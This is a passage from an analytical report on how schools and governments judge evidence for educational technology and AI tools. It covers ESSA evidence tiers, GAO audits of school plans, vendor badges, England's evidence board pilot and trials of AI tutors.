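The plan also proposes that purchasing websites show districts the WWC's evidence ratings before the districts buy educational technology. If the WWC stopped reviewing programs, those websites would have fewer and fewer current ratings to show, and probably very few for AI products. Northern suggests that other organizations could use the WWC's criteria to vet popular programs. They might work faster, but they would also need funding, and funding from vendors would give them a reason to please those vendors.

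The Department did not commit to the recommendations, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). Mahnken (2026) reported in *A Year After Deep Cuts* that staffing and legal obstacles also stood in the way.

The WWC continued to review individual studies. On February 5, IES's *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) announced 271 new study reviews since October and two changes to make the process more efficient. That is a lot of work for a clearinghouse whose parent agency had lost most of its staff, although reviewing one study takes less work than rating a program on all the research about it. In December 2026, GAO found that IES still had not settled its future direction. A district can still look up the WWC's existing ratings, but it has no assurance that the WWC will ever rate the AI tutor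 it is considering.

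## What schools did under the tier rules

Ratings can improve what schools buy only if somebody consults them, and ESSA gives some officials a strong reason to. Every school that a state identifies for comprehensive support, a group that includes the lowest-performing ones, must have an improvement plan with evidence-based interventions. The district writes the plan with school leaders, teachers and parents, and the state must approve it. GAO's *Education Could Enhance Oversight of School Improvement Activities* (2024) examines a national sample of these plans.

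### The audit of school plans

The auditors drew 100 schools at random from a list of 5,112. Ten did not belong in the study (one had closed, for example), leaving 90 schools' plans to review, mostly for the 2021–22 school year. They looked for three things the law requires: an assessment of the school's needs, a discussion of resource inequities (such as unequal access to good teachers), and evidence-based interventions.

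| What the plan appeared to contain | Share of plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A needs assessment | 73% | 63–82% |
| A discussion of resource inequities | 52% | 42–63% |
| At least one intervention of any kind | 86% | 77–92% |
| All three of the above | 42% | 32–52% |
| An intervention supported by a high-quality study | 58% | 48–68% |
| An intervention that high-quality studies found ineffective | 18% | 11–27% |

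The 42 percent figure, which got the most attention, is a poor measure of whether schools chose evidence-based strategies. GAO gave a plan credit for the third element if it named any specific strategy for improving results. The auditors did not check whether the strategy met the legal definition of "evidence-based", because no complete list of qualifying programs exists. A plan could therefore get credit for a tutoring program that nobody had studied. Plans more often lacked a discussion of resource inequities (48 percent) than an intervention (14 percent).

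The last two rows are more informative, because for these the auditors looked up the interventions in the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC). The 58 percent may be too low, because the WWC reviews only the kinds of study that can support the top two tiers and has not reviewed all of those. A program backed only by good correlational studies would have counted as unsupported. But the figure may also overstate how well evidence supported the plans, since a plan needed only one supported intervention to count, whatever else the school intended to do.

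The 18 percent amounts to about 16 of the 90 plans. Some of their interventions may have been legal, because one positive study is enough to qualify for a tier. Other plans used programs with the wrong students. One school intended to give kindergartners a reading program that had been effective only in higher grades. Department officials told the auditors that trying a program with a new group of students can be reasonable, especially if the school evaluates it.

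GAO did not judge whether any plan complied with the law. It also did not examine how well schools carried out their plans or whether achievement rose, as Klein (2024) noted in *Low-Performing Schools Are Left to Languish by Districts and States, Watchdog Finds*.

### Who checked the evidence

States had approved these plans, including the ones with ineffective programs. The Education Department oversees the states, but its officials told GAO that they did not check whether interventions met the law's definition because they did not consider that the Department's role. They reviewed the states' procedures instead. Of nine states they examined between February 2020 and July 2023, one did not require plans to include evidence-based interventions. Another did not check that districts had promised that the interventions they bought with school-improvement money qualified as evidence-based.

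States and districts also chose which plans the Department saw. The Department agreed to pick the plans itself, starting in spring 2024. Two years later it suspended its comprehensive reviews of how states carry out ESSA, as Klein (2026) reported in *Ed. Dept. Isn't Ensuring States Get Reliable Chronic Absence Data, Watchdog Says*.

Some state officials admit that the requirement had become a formality. *Examining State Education Agency Perspectives on School Improvement Supports* (Levitan and Skubel, 2026), a study for the advocacy group EdTrust, draws on interviews with administrators in 11 states and Washington, D.C. One administrator said that providing evidence-based strategies had been "more of a checking of the box exercise" in the past, and that some schools resisted when the state began to ask for more.

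Districts do not always follow simpler rules either. The Institute of Education Sciences (2026) examined Title IV-A, a flexible federal grant that requires districts receiving $30,000 or more to spend minimum amounts in three areas. In 2021–22, while schools were still coping with the pandemic, about half of those districts did not meet the minimums. Anyone can check compliance with that rule by adding up a district's spending, so it would be surprising if districts had followed a rule about research designs more closely.

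### Where officials went for advice

GAO interviewed seven leaders from three schools and held discussions with ten officials from six districts to learn how officials wrote the plans. Several district officials called finding evidence-based interventions the hardest of the three requirements. Two said the legal definition was hard to understand. None of the seven school leaders had heard of the WWC. Two said they often asked colleagues for recommendations or posted in social media groups. Two district officials and one school leader had turned to vendors or paid consultants.

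Answers from 17 people cannot show how common these practices are. Asking colleagues can be useful, since a principal who has used an AI tutor for a year knows whether the headsets worked and whether teachers stopped using it by November. But neither that principal nor the members of a social media group can know what the children would have scored without the tutor. Asking the vendor is riskier, because a company that sells an AI tutor will readily supply a study and the name of a tier but has no reason to mention studies that found no effect.

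### One district's spending

Even an official who looks for evidence may stop too soon. For *What Does It Mean to Call a Program 'Evidence-Based' Anyway?*, Hollands, Chang and Holmes (2021) worked with a large Southern school district to find out how much of its Title I money went to activities supported by evidence. They examined three years of pre-pandemic spending by the district office and four schools.

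They first counted an activity as evidence-based if a single experimental, quasi-experimental or correlational study had found gains among students of about the same age, which roughly matches ESSA's top three tiers. By this standard, 70 percent of the money went to evidence-based activities. They then rated each activity on all the relevant studies they could find in four databases, including the WWC and Evidence for ESSA, and the share fell to 50 percent. Two of every seven dollars spent on activities that met the one-study rule therefore went to activities that the evidence as a whole did not support.

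The exact figures apply to one district and four of its schools, and the second depends on the researchers' judgment about how to sum up conflicting studies. The other half of the money was not necessarily wasted. Hollands and colleagues found no rigorous studies of school nurses, for example, but few people would close the nurse's office for that reason. A program with a mixed record may also help a little, since even large trials often miss small effects. Still, the 20-percentage-point gap is direct evidence that the one-study rule affects real budgets.

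Hollands and colleagues also warned that the rule can favor programs that researchers have hardly studied. The more often researchers study a program, the less likely it is that every result will be good. More studies also give a program more chances at the one positive result it needs, but a vendor with one positive trial already has Tier 1 under the statute. A second trial cannot raise that tier, and it could produce the program's first result that isn't positive.

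The hypothetical market from the discussion of theory shows how misleading a perfect record can be. One product in five works, and each study detects a working product half the time and wrongly favors a useless one 2.5 percent of the time. If researchers publish every study, the chances are as follows:

| Record | Chance that the product works |
|---|---|
| One study, positive | 83% |
| Five studies, two positive | 93% |
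| Five studies, one positive | 26% |

All three products get the same tier because their studies used the same design. An official who looks only at the tier will treat the third product like the second. One who distrusts mixed results will pass over the second, even though it is the most promising of the three.

Reading all the studies took Hollands and colleagues a year, even though they were trained to do it. They thought it unrealistic to expect the same of people in schools and district offices, and wanted state departments and district headquarters to give schools more specific guidance.

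### Who uses the What Works Clearinghouse

The WWC was meant to do this reading for officials. In *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”*, Hess, an education commentator who has trained teachers and school leaders since the 1990s, wrote that he had never met an educator who had used it. The article is a satire in which three apparently invented teachers, who go to Pinterest for everyday problems, try to learn something from the WWC's practice guides. They find advice that any student teacher could give, such as using clear language in mathematics, and recommendations based mainly on the opinion of the guide's panel.

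The joke has some basis. By Hess's account, the WWC's guide to teaching algebra rated the evidence for two of its three recommendations as minimal. But the people Amber Northern consulted valued the practice guides most. Those people and Hess's acquaintances may both be unrepresentative of teachers.

Better evidence on who reads the WWC is scarce. Penuel et al. (2017) surveyed school and district leaders across the country and concluded that they would welcome efforts to promote the use of evidence, but this does not show that they use it. There seem to be no published figures on visits to the WWC's website, and a simple count would not show who the visitors were, because it would mix principals with graduate students and vendors checking their own ratings.

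Defenders of the WWC can reply that teachers were never its main users. In GAO's 2019 survey of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., officials in 30 states described it as moderately or very helpful. The education magazine Phi Delta Kappan reported that states have helped districts choose improvement strategies in various ways, including with lists of approved vendors. A teacher who has never heard of the WWC may therefore use a program that a state official found there.

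Grant programs use the tiers too. According to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *ESSA Action Guide*, applicants for federal grants to full-service community schools get preference if their activities have evidence in one of the top three tiers. The federal program for education innovation and some others accept evidence from any of the four. Applicants who want preference have to find out what evidence exists or pay a grant writer to do it.

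This reply is right about who reads the ratings, but it leaves open whether schools benefit. Nearly one in five approved improvement plans contained a program that the WWC's own reviews showed to be ineffective, which state officials should have caught if they had used the WWC to screen the plans. In the same 2019 survey, 34 states said that it was moderately or very challenging to help schools select evidence-based interventions. HuffPost's *Title I* praised preference points in grant competitions as a painless way to encourage proven programs, but considered it much harder to get those programs into formula funding such as Title I, where districts do not compete and so have no use for extra points.

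### Whether the rules changed what schools bought

The rules affected some purchases, though not always as Congress intended. EdWeek Market Brief's *Finding ‘Evidence’-Backed ESSA Strategies a Challenge for Districts, Report Finds* describes research by the Center on Education Policy on school-improvement spending. Some districts wrongly thought they had to cancel all their vendor contracts. Others looked for vendors with the necessary evidence and struggled to find any, which at least suggests that officials were asking vendors for evidence. Results for America (2021), an organization that campaigns for evidence-based policy, said that in some areas ESSA's 93 evidence provisions were changing how education leaders make decisions.

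Asking districts for evidence may not change what they buy, however. EdCentral summarizes a study by Lauren Yoshizawa, who observed meetings and interviewed staff in three districts of one state. The state offered optional training on the WWC and Evidence for ESSA, and gave districts a handbook on how to document their initiatives and justify decisions with research. A district can follow such a handbook just as easily after choosing a program as before, by searching for a study of that program. In International Education News' *Remedying Educational Inequities to Build a Just Future* (2024), Yoshizawa questioned the conventional assumption that officials select programs because the evidence shows they work.

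Researchers would need comparable figures from before and after the law to find out whether it changed spending. The best description of the earlier period is *Why federal spending on disadvantaged students (Title I) doesn’t work* (Dynarski and Kainz, 2015), published just before ESSA became law. Dynarski and Kainz found that a large share of principals spent Title I money on training for teachers, which many studies had shown to be ineffective. But they did not calculate how much of the money went to activities with evidence. Hollands and colleagues later calculated this share for one district as 50 percent, and without earlier figures we can't tell whether that was an improvement.

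### Whether students learned more

The effect on students is even harder to measure because the tier rules applied to the whole country, so researchers have no states without them for comparison. The pandemic also disrupted schools a few years after the rules took effect. GAO's *Characteristics and Turnaround Strategies of Schools Identified for Comprehensive Support and Improvement* (2026) found that 46 percent of the schools identified in 2019–20 had left the category by 2022–23. That share is a poor measure of how much schools improved. It ranged from 93 percent in Vermont to 1 percent in Ohio, probably in large part because states set different conditions for leaving.

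For the same report, the auditors interviewed educators in 25 state agencies, districts and schools about how schools get off the list. Six strategies came up in more than half of the interviews:

- winning staff over to a clear mission
- raising expectations
- getting teachers to plan together
- using data to adjust lessons
- training teachers in what they specifically need
- keeping up the improvements

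The educators' list did not include choosing programs by their evidence rating. They may have taken good programs for granted, or the choice of program may matter less than people who write about evidence tend to think. Hollands and colleagues mention a district where Reading Recovery, a tutoring program with ample evidence from elsewhere, was not producing good results overall. Instead of dropping it, officials checked whether the schools with the most struggling readers had their fair share of trained teachers.

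Money is another obstacle. Klein reported an analysis by the advocacy group All4Ed of schools that nine states had identified for improvement. In all but one of those states, at least a quarter of the schools spent less per pupil the year after they were identified. A school whose budget has just shrunk by $1,000 per pupil will struggle to pay for a well-tested tutoring program, even if its plan calls for one.

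ESSA replaced School Improvement Grants, which gave more than $7 billion to struggling schools that adopted one of a few federally prescribed strategies, such as replacing the principal and half the staff. According to Klein, a federal evaluation found that the grants had no significant effect on test scores or graduation. Even if the tier rules have achieved nothing, they have done about as well as the grants and cost less.

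Grant programs provide cleaner evidence because they require evaluations. The Investing in Innovation Fund, which began in 2009, was one of the government's first tiered programs. According to the Institute of Education Sciences, some grants paid to develop and test new ideas in a few places, others paid to test proven strategies on a larger scale, and all required an independent evaluation. Applicants with more evidence could get more money. In the final results of the $1.4 billion program, Sparks (2018) reported that nine of the 67 grants with completed evaluations (13 percent) had both close implementation and strong positive effects.

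Nine successes may be a respectable number, since many of the grants went to untried ideas. The program also gave the tiers a use they lack in ordinary purchasing, because a grantee with little evidence had to pay for a real study, not just promise one. But the studies tested only the projects that received grants, so they don't show whether schools choose better when they have tiers to guide them.

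The most encouraging result comes from California. *The Achievement Effects of Scaling Early Literacy Reforms* (Novicoff and Dee, 2026) evaluated grants for research-based reading instruction in the state's lowest-performing schools. The schools received about $1,000 per student, teacher training, and some freedom in how to spend the money within set guidelines. Experts helped them write their plans and oversaw the process. The preregistered quasi-experiment found that the grants significantly improved English achievement at a reasonable cost.

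California involved experts while schools were still writing their plans, but under ESSA it is often unclear whether anyone with training looks at the evidence at all. The grants combined money, training and oversight, so the study can't show which mattered. But the result fits English trials in which research summaries sent to thousands of schools had no detectable effect on reading. If expert help made the difference, a district choosing an AI tutor would gain more from an hour with someone who can assess the vendor's study than from another evidence label on the product.

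On August 13, 2025, Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, asked GAO to examine how the evidence requirements affect the way selected states and districts choose interventions, what obstacles they face, and how the Department could help. In his letter, which the committee's Democrats published, he cited the school leaders who relied on colleagues and social media. GAO does not appear to have published an answer by early December 2026. It published a report on low-performing schools in March 2026, but began that work ten months before the letter. Because Scott asked how officials choose programs, even a full answer would probably not show whether the rules helped students learn more.

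## Vendors' claims and badges under audit

An official who asks a vendor for evidence will nearly always get something, such as a badge, a brochure or a completed form. In 2026 several organizations published checks on the evidence behind such materials. They examined popular classroom software in the United States, evidence that companies submitted to a review board in England, and forms on which vendors describe AI products to American local governments.

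### How many tools have evidence

In the broadest count, Instructure (2026), which makes the Canvas learning platform, and the nonprofit InnovateEDU reviewed 150 of the technologies that American schools use most. Forty percent of the tools built for education had evidence that met an ESSA tier, compared with 2 percent of the general consumer tools.

| Highest tier | Share of all education tools | Share of education tools with any ESSA evidence |
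|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong | 2% | 5% |
| 2. Moderate | 5% | 13% |
| 3. Promising | 14% | 35% |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | 19% | 48% |
| No ESSA evidence found | 60% | – |

(Instructure's press release presents the tier figures as shares of the tools that have evidence. But they add up to 40 percent, so they must be shares of all the education tools. The last column follows from them.)

Only 21 percent of the education tools had a study that found a benefit, and the 2 percent in the top tier amount to at most three products. If an official hears that a popular tool has "ESSA evidence" but not which tier, there is about an even chance that it has only a rationale.

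Instructure chose the tools from usage data for August to December 2025, which it collected through a free browser add-on for schools. It then searched for public research that "recognized third-party reviewers" had verified as meeting an ESSA tier, and recorded the highest tier for each tool. Because this method counts verified labels, a tool with an excellent trial that no reviewer had looked at would count as having no evidence, while a tool with one positive study and five disappointing ones would get full credit. Government Technology's headline, *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence*, slightly overstates the finding, because some of the other 60 percent may have studies that nobody has verified.

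The most popular tools, though, probably have more evidence than the rest of the market, since their makers have had more time and money to collect it. *Schools Spend Billions on AI, But Struggle to Figure Out What’s Worth Buying* (Sequeira, 2026) cites another Instructure report that found districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools. A new AI tutor is much more likely to be one of the less popular tools than one of the top 150.

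Earlier counts aren't enough to tell whether things are improving. K-12 Dive (2023) reported that about a quarter of the most-used tools met ESSA requirements. According to eSchool News (2025), 45 percent of the tools in a top-40 list did, up from 32 percent a year before. But that rise amounts to about five tools, and the list may have changed. The 2025 announcement described ESSA-aligned research as "independently reviewed evidence of a tool's effectiveness in improving student outcomes". If the mix of tiers was similar to the one in 2026, that description was untrue of nearly half the tools.

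### The company that counted the badges

Instructure has a stake in the result. In December 2022 it acquired LearnPlatform, whose products included "ESSA Evidence Badges", according to THE Journal's *Instructure Acquires Ed Tech Evaluation Provider LearnPlatform* (2023). Instructure's web page *How to Choose Classroom Technology That is Safe and Effective* (2026), where districts can request the 150-tool report, also promotes "Evidence as a Service".

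Instructure also makes classroom software. In the press release about the count, it called Canvas the only learning management system with Level III research. Its *Resource Center* lists a document explaining why Canvas meets the requirements for Level IV, though that document may simply be older. It also lists a document about a logic model that Instructure developed for its own product, Mastery Connect.

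This could distort the count in either direction. A low count helps sell evidence services, because vendors without a badge will feel they need one. But Instructure also decided which reviewers to recognize, and its press release did not name them. If it recognized its own badges, a vendor could move from the table's "no evidence" row to the rationale row by becoming an Instructure customer.

The 21 percent figure seems more likely to overstate than understate the share of tools with verified evidence, because vendors have reason to complain if Instructure overlooks a verified study but not if it rates them too generously. An outside researcher could settle the question with a list of the 150 tools and the name of the reviewer who verified each one.

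### What a rationale badge takes

Certifiers set their own procedures for awarding Tier 4, but the statute's two conditions imply most of the steps for the company with the AI reading tutor:

1. It draws a logic model that connects the tutor's features to better reading.
2. It cites sound research for the connections, such as studies of children who read aloud to an adult.
3. It plans or starts a study of the tutor itself.
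4. It sends these documents to a certifier, who checks them against the tier's requirements.
5. If the certifier approves, it puts the badge on its website.

The legal test does not require the certifier to open the tutor or visit a classroom. The vendor pays for writing the logic model, starting a study and any certifier's fee. The person who writes the logic model may work for the vendor, as happened with Mastery Connect. An official shown such a badge could reasonably ask who wrote the logic model, who reviewed it, what the vendor paid for the review and when the study will finish.

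Natalia Kucirkova, who directs a research center on educational technology, and Michael Levine, a veteran of children's media, called the tier "too permissive" in an opinion article for The Hechinger Report. They complained that a company has to show some logic behind its product, but nobody checks whether that logic is sound. Their criticism may be unfair to the more careful certifiers, but even a logic model that passes a strict review is only a prediction that the product will work.

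Kucirkova and Levine also objected to the number of badges. They counted seven certification providers in one public index, and pointed out that one certifier might call a product "usable" while another found it "pedagogically unsound". Both verdicts can be true, since a tutor can be easy to use and teach badly, but an official who sees the first badge may never learn of the second verdict.

One proposal was for an independent body to give each product a quality score that combined safety, data use, efficacy, cost and several other things. A single score would be quick to read, but an AI tutor that raised reading scores and leaked children's recordings could come out as average, so a buyer would do better with separate scores.

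### Does the low tier help small firms?

The main defense of Tier 4 is that small companies can't afford trials. Kucirkova and Levine accept part of this argument, describing randomized trials as too expensive for some products and not always appropriate. The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Check*, an English guide for buyers, similarly argues that formal studies cost a lot and need schools with time to take part, so a school may have to rely partly on theory. For example, good evidence shows that students remember more when they practice recalling what they have learned, so an app that uses this method well has a reasonable basis even if nobody has tested the app.

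This argument is fair for a start-up with no customers, but much weaker for the products in Instructure's count. The 19 percent with only a rationale were among the most-used tools in American schools, so their makers had plenty of students to study and usually a lot of data about them. Some of those companies may be small, but their products are not too new or obscure to study.

Whether the tier has brought small firms into schools is unknown, because no study seems to have followed start-ups that earned the badge and similar ones that didn't. Kucirkova and Levine would add another tier for products that companies design and study together with teachers. Working with teachers this way might be cheaper for a small firm than a trial and would probably produce software that teachers find easier to use, but it would not show a district whether children learned more.

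### Old research and new AI features

A vendor can also have real evidence for a product that has since changed. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), by the curriculum reviewer EdReports, examined the public claims of ten companies: four of the largest publishers of teaching materials, three mid-sized curriculum providers and three digital companies. They promised much the same things, including personalized lessons, saved time and human oversight, and were more specific about what an AI feature would achieve than about how.

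EdReports found that the companies frequently cited research on their established products. That research often predated the AI, and evidence on the AI features was much less common.

Suppose a publisher tested a phonics program in 2019, earned Tier 2, and in 2026 added an AI feature that writes new reading passages on request. The publisher can keep advertising the tier because neither legal definition has a rule about versions. But no child in the study read a passage written by the AI. Even well-written passages may contain letter patterns the class hasn't reached, which would undermine the sequence that made the original program work. EdReports raised this general problem of fit with the surrounding lessons and found that companies seldom addressed it.

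This kind of borrowed evidence is harder to notice than missing evidence. A start-up that sells only an AI tutor has no older research to cite, so a buyer can see the gap. An established publisher has many studies, and someone has to check their dates to see which ones predate its AI product.

EdReports looked at only ten companies, which it chose to represent different parts of the market, not at random. It tested no products and used only public information, so it would have missed any study that a vendor shows to customers privately. But vendors don't usually hide good results, and the pattern is what one would expect from features that are only a year or two old.

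EdReports found that existing frameworks and certifications for AI mostly cover issues such as privacy, safety, bias and whether systems work together, and that there is no standard way to compare whether AI features improve learning. In Instructure's review, 33 percent of the tools were certified as working with other systems, and 15 percent of the 100 most-used tools were certified for usability. A vendor can honestly earn several such badges without any of them concerning learning.

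Some reviewers have begun to evaluate AI products directly. *New Project Identifies Strengths and Weaknesses of a Collection of AI Learning Tools* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a portal whose reviewers found strengths in some tools but warned that others could hurt achievement.

### The English pilot

England's Department for Education paid for an EdTech Evidence Board to review vendors' evidence on behalf of schools. The Chartered College of Teaching, the professional body for teachers, ran a pilot from April 2025 to March 2026 with what it called a "small number" of companies. Each company submitted a portfolio of its own evidence. Trained reviewers assessed the portfolios, and seven board members appointed by the College ratified the results.

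The Chartered College of Teaching's draft *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (January 2026) begins with six entry conditions. A product had to be available to UK schools or colleges and meet expectations on accessibility, data protection, safety, cyber security and compatibility. The ESSA tiers cover none of these conditions. Reviewers then applied six core criteria, each with steps running roughly from early to mature evidence.

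| Criterion | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to evidence | The company plans to gather evidence as it develops the product | It evaluates the effect of its improvements |
| Educational need | A logic model or similar document states the intended effects | Research on the product indicates that it meets a plausible need |
| Design | A logic model or similar document explains how the product should work | Research on the product has informed its design |
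| Users' experience | The company uses analytics to understand and improve use | Data or feedback has improved users' experience |
| Potential to help | Theory suggests that the product may help | Evidence covers a range of settings and users |
| Impact | Evidence shows positive effects on teachers or learners | Evidence shows benefits for disadvantaged pupils that help to narrow gaps |

A company with a good logic model and a few references could reach the first step on need, design and potential. Only the last criterion requires a measured effect, and the draft doesn't specify how to measure it or set rules on comparison groups or the number of pupils. A product can reach the first step by reducing teachers' workload. A portfolio could therefore look respectable on most of the criteria without a study that would earn even Tier 3.

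The English criteria are stricter than ESSA in one respect. Under the impact heading, reviewers also look for evidence that the company has investigated possible harm, for example to pupils' learning, motivation or well-being. No ESSA tier requires vendors to do this.

Even by these flexible criteria, the evidence was poor. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'*, reported that many firms made claims about their products but most of the claims were "impossible to substantiate". Such claims may still be true. But if a company says its software saves teachers five hours a week and has never measured their hours, neither the company nor a reviewer knows whether it does.

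A small pilot can't show how common such claims are across the market. But companies that let reviewers read their evidence are probably prouder of it than most, so other companies' evidence may well be worse.

The industry had some influence on the project through the head of EdTech Impact, which runs a large online marketplace for educational technology, who joined its advisory group. That is a reason to watch how any permanent scheme develops, though vendors would hardly have chosen the pilot's conclusion.

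In June 2026, *What does good EdTech evidence really look like* (Bett, 2026), an article from the organizers of a large education technology show, said the board was not an accreditation scheme. By October, ministers planned to consult on creating such a scheme. *Ministers plan ‘ed tech certification scheme’* (Kenney, 2026) reported that the government had not said what the standards would be, when the scheme might start or whether companies would have to take part. If certification is voluntary, a company with no evidence to show can stay away, and schools won't be able to tell it from one that has evidence but hasn't yet applied.

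Until then, schools have the Chartered College's guide. It tells buyers to ask who paid for a study and whether the evidence concerns the current version of the product. Those questions would expose the publisher in the phonics example. For buyers with time for only one question, the guide suggests asking what result to expect from 15 minutes' use a day, and what evidence supports the answer. This is a clever question because a vendor will struggle to answer it if its best figures come from the few students who used the program as recommended.

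### The forms that vendors fill in for local governments

City and county governments also buy AI for jobs such as reviewing building permits and answering residents' questions, but they have no equivalent of the ESSA tiers. Many use a form instead. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public organizations, publishes an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

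Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 with a published rubric. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data.

The answers about performance were the most disappointing. More than half the forms (21) gave no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the vendors that gave numbers described their testing well enough to get the top score. None had used a public dataset either, so an outsider could not repeat the tests.

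One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose 80 of 100 test questions were easy ones about office hours and 20 were harder ones about who qualifies for a benefit. A chatbot could answer all the easy questions correctly, get half of the harder ones wrong and still score 90 percent. Asked about performance, another vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. A city might want to save that time, but it would also want to know whether the reports were accurate.

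The vendors said little because they expected that anything they wrote to a government could become public and reach their competitors. Many had also built their products on another company's model and could not see its training data. These reasons explain thin answers about training data better than they explain missing test results. A vendor can test its own chatbot without knowing how the underlying model was trained, and publishing an error rate does not reveal a trade secret. Some vendors saw the form mainly as advertising, and one told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product.

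This sample, too, probably makes the market look better than it is, because these vendors volunteered to complete the form for a coalition that promotes responsible AI. But an official may learn much more in a meeting than from a public document, and can ask there what a vendor means by "high accuracy". Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start such conversations.

The coalition has considered a "GovAI Stamp of Approval", and the researchers asked officials what a vendor should have to do to earn one. In one version, a vendor with a better form would get a higher badge. The researchers did not report what officials thought of the idea, but found that agencies often rely on existing certificates as rough signs of a well-run company. These include SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data, and certificates for ISO's international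 standards. No comparable certificates existed for a model's behavior, its bias or its suitability for a particular job.

Kuehnert and colleagues advised the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. The coalition's reviewers check mainly whether a form is complete. A badge for a well-completed form would therefore favor the vendor that has the best writer, and Tier 4 has the same weakness.

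### AllHere

The best-known failed AI purchase in American schools was a chatbot that AllHere, a start-up, supplied to the Los Angeles school district, the second-largest in the country. Kucirkova and Levine recounted that the chatbot attracted wide attention in March 2024 and that the company collapsed three months later without delivering what it had promised. The problem was non-delivery rather than a subtle flaw in research design. Sequeira reported that the district had paid $3 million. AllHere filed for bankruptcy, prosecutors charged its founder with fraud, and the district's superintendent later resigned.

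Kucirkova and Levine blamed the lack of systems for assessing educational technology. That explanation is only partly convincing, at least if such a system means a set of evidence tiers. Limiting purchases to the top three tiers would have stopped the sale, but only by excluding every product too new to have a finished study. The chatbot would probably have qualified under Tier 4, since a rationale and a plan for a study don't show that the company will still exist when the study ends.

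None of the tiers covers a vendor's finances or its ability to finish the software. The precautions most likely to have helped were ordinary ones, such as checking the vendor's accounts and paying in stages for completed work.

A pilot would also have helped. Sequeira describes how Sumner County in Tennessee tried Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. Five days is long enough to confirm that the software exists and that a teacher can use it, though too short to tell whether children read better. In the second stage, the other half of the classrooms gave the district a comparison group. If officials had chosen the classrooms by lottery, they would have had a small randomized trial.

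Data protection is a separate problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, an unnamed start-up under contract to the Los Angeles district misused student data. No ESSA tier would have caught that either. England's entry conditions might have, if reviewers had checked how the company used the data as well as its policy.

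Some districts deal with this by contract. Allentown, Pennsylvania, requires that student data and chat logs remain the district's property and bars vendors from using them to train AI. In California, vendors can sign a standard privacy agreement, and districts can look up who has signed. A district can enforce a contract in court, unlike a badge, but this helps little if the vendor has gone bankrupt.

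The memo also recommends that buyers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect discipline or placement, find out who validated the product and whether that person stood to gain from the sale. The same questions would be useful for any product with an evidence badge.

### How much of this is gaming?

The audits found that vendors make many claims they can't support, cite old research for new features, and often leave out test results even when a buyer asks for them. Among popular education tools with an ESSA label, the lowest tier is the most common. All of this would mislead a trusting buyer, whatever the vendors intended. But the audits don't establish that vendors are gaming the standards, which would mean meeting the wording while avoiding the purpose.

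Vendors' motives are mostly a matter of suspicion. A company with only a rationale may be avoiding a trial it expects to fail, but it may also lack the money for one, or have found that its customers never ask for more. Kuehnert and colleagues said they were not accusing vendors of bad faith. The fraud charge against AllHere's founder is the most serious allegation in any of these cases, and there is no sign that an evidence tier played a part in it. There is also no proof that certifiers are lenient with the vendors who pay them. Checking this would require knowing how many applicants each certifier rejects.

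A good test of Tier 4 would be to check whether vendors have published the study it requires. A vendor that earned the badge in 2022 has had four years to finish. If most of these vendors have published a result, good or bad, the tier is doing what Congress intended. If most still display the same badge but have published nothing, they are using a promise of evidence in place of evidence. Instructure's annual counts don't show how many have published, because they cover a different set of tools each time and don't follow individual products.

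Certifiers could answer this question from their own files, since they know when they awarded each badge and what study the vendor described. They could also print the study's due date on the badge and withdraw the badge if no results appeared by then. A company that published its results on time would lose nothing, and an official with no training in statistics could read the date.

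## Trials of AI teaching tools

Researchers published several large randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026, so at least some AI products can reach the top tier, although defenders of the lowest tier argue that many companies can't afford a trial. It is less clear how long a trial's results stay true, because a vendor can replace the model inside a tutor overnight without the product losing its tier.

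Three of the trials are useful to compare because their results differ so much. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers math lessons in Sierra Leone that used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in one Tennessee school district. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and each course's materials.

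| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | About 2,500 in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in math | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Lottery among | 48 classrooms in 12 schools | 53 grade groups in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use | About 15 hours in total | About 30 minutes of practice a week, with few messages to the tutor | About 15% of students opened the tutor |
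| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 where sections of the same course could be compared |

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Within each school and grade, Google and Fab AI chose half of the classrooms by lottery to use Gemini in two of their four weekly math lessons. Teachers planned these lessons themselves. Students worked in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer, then discussed what they had learned as a class.

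A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google helped run the study, so a buyer might suspect a developer effect, but the team took most of the precautions that critics of developers' studies recommend. It preregistered the trial, hired an outside company to write and score the tests, and included students in the analysis whether or not they used Gemini for the intended 12 hours.

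The result is still imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. It also came entirely from the older students, with an estimated effect of about +0.35 in grade 8 and −0.08 in grade 7. The negative figure was statistically significant, but the usual significance tests are unreliable with only 16 classrooms, so it is safer to conclude that grade 7 showed no sign of a benefit. Students who were already good at math gained more than the rest.

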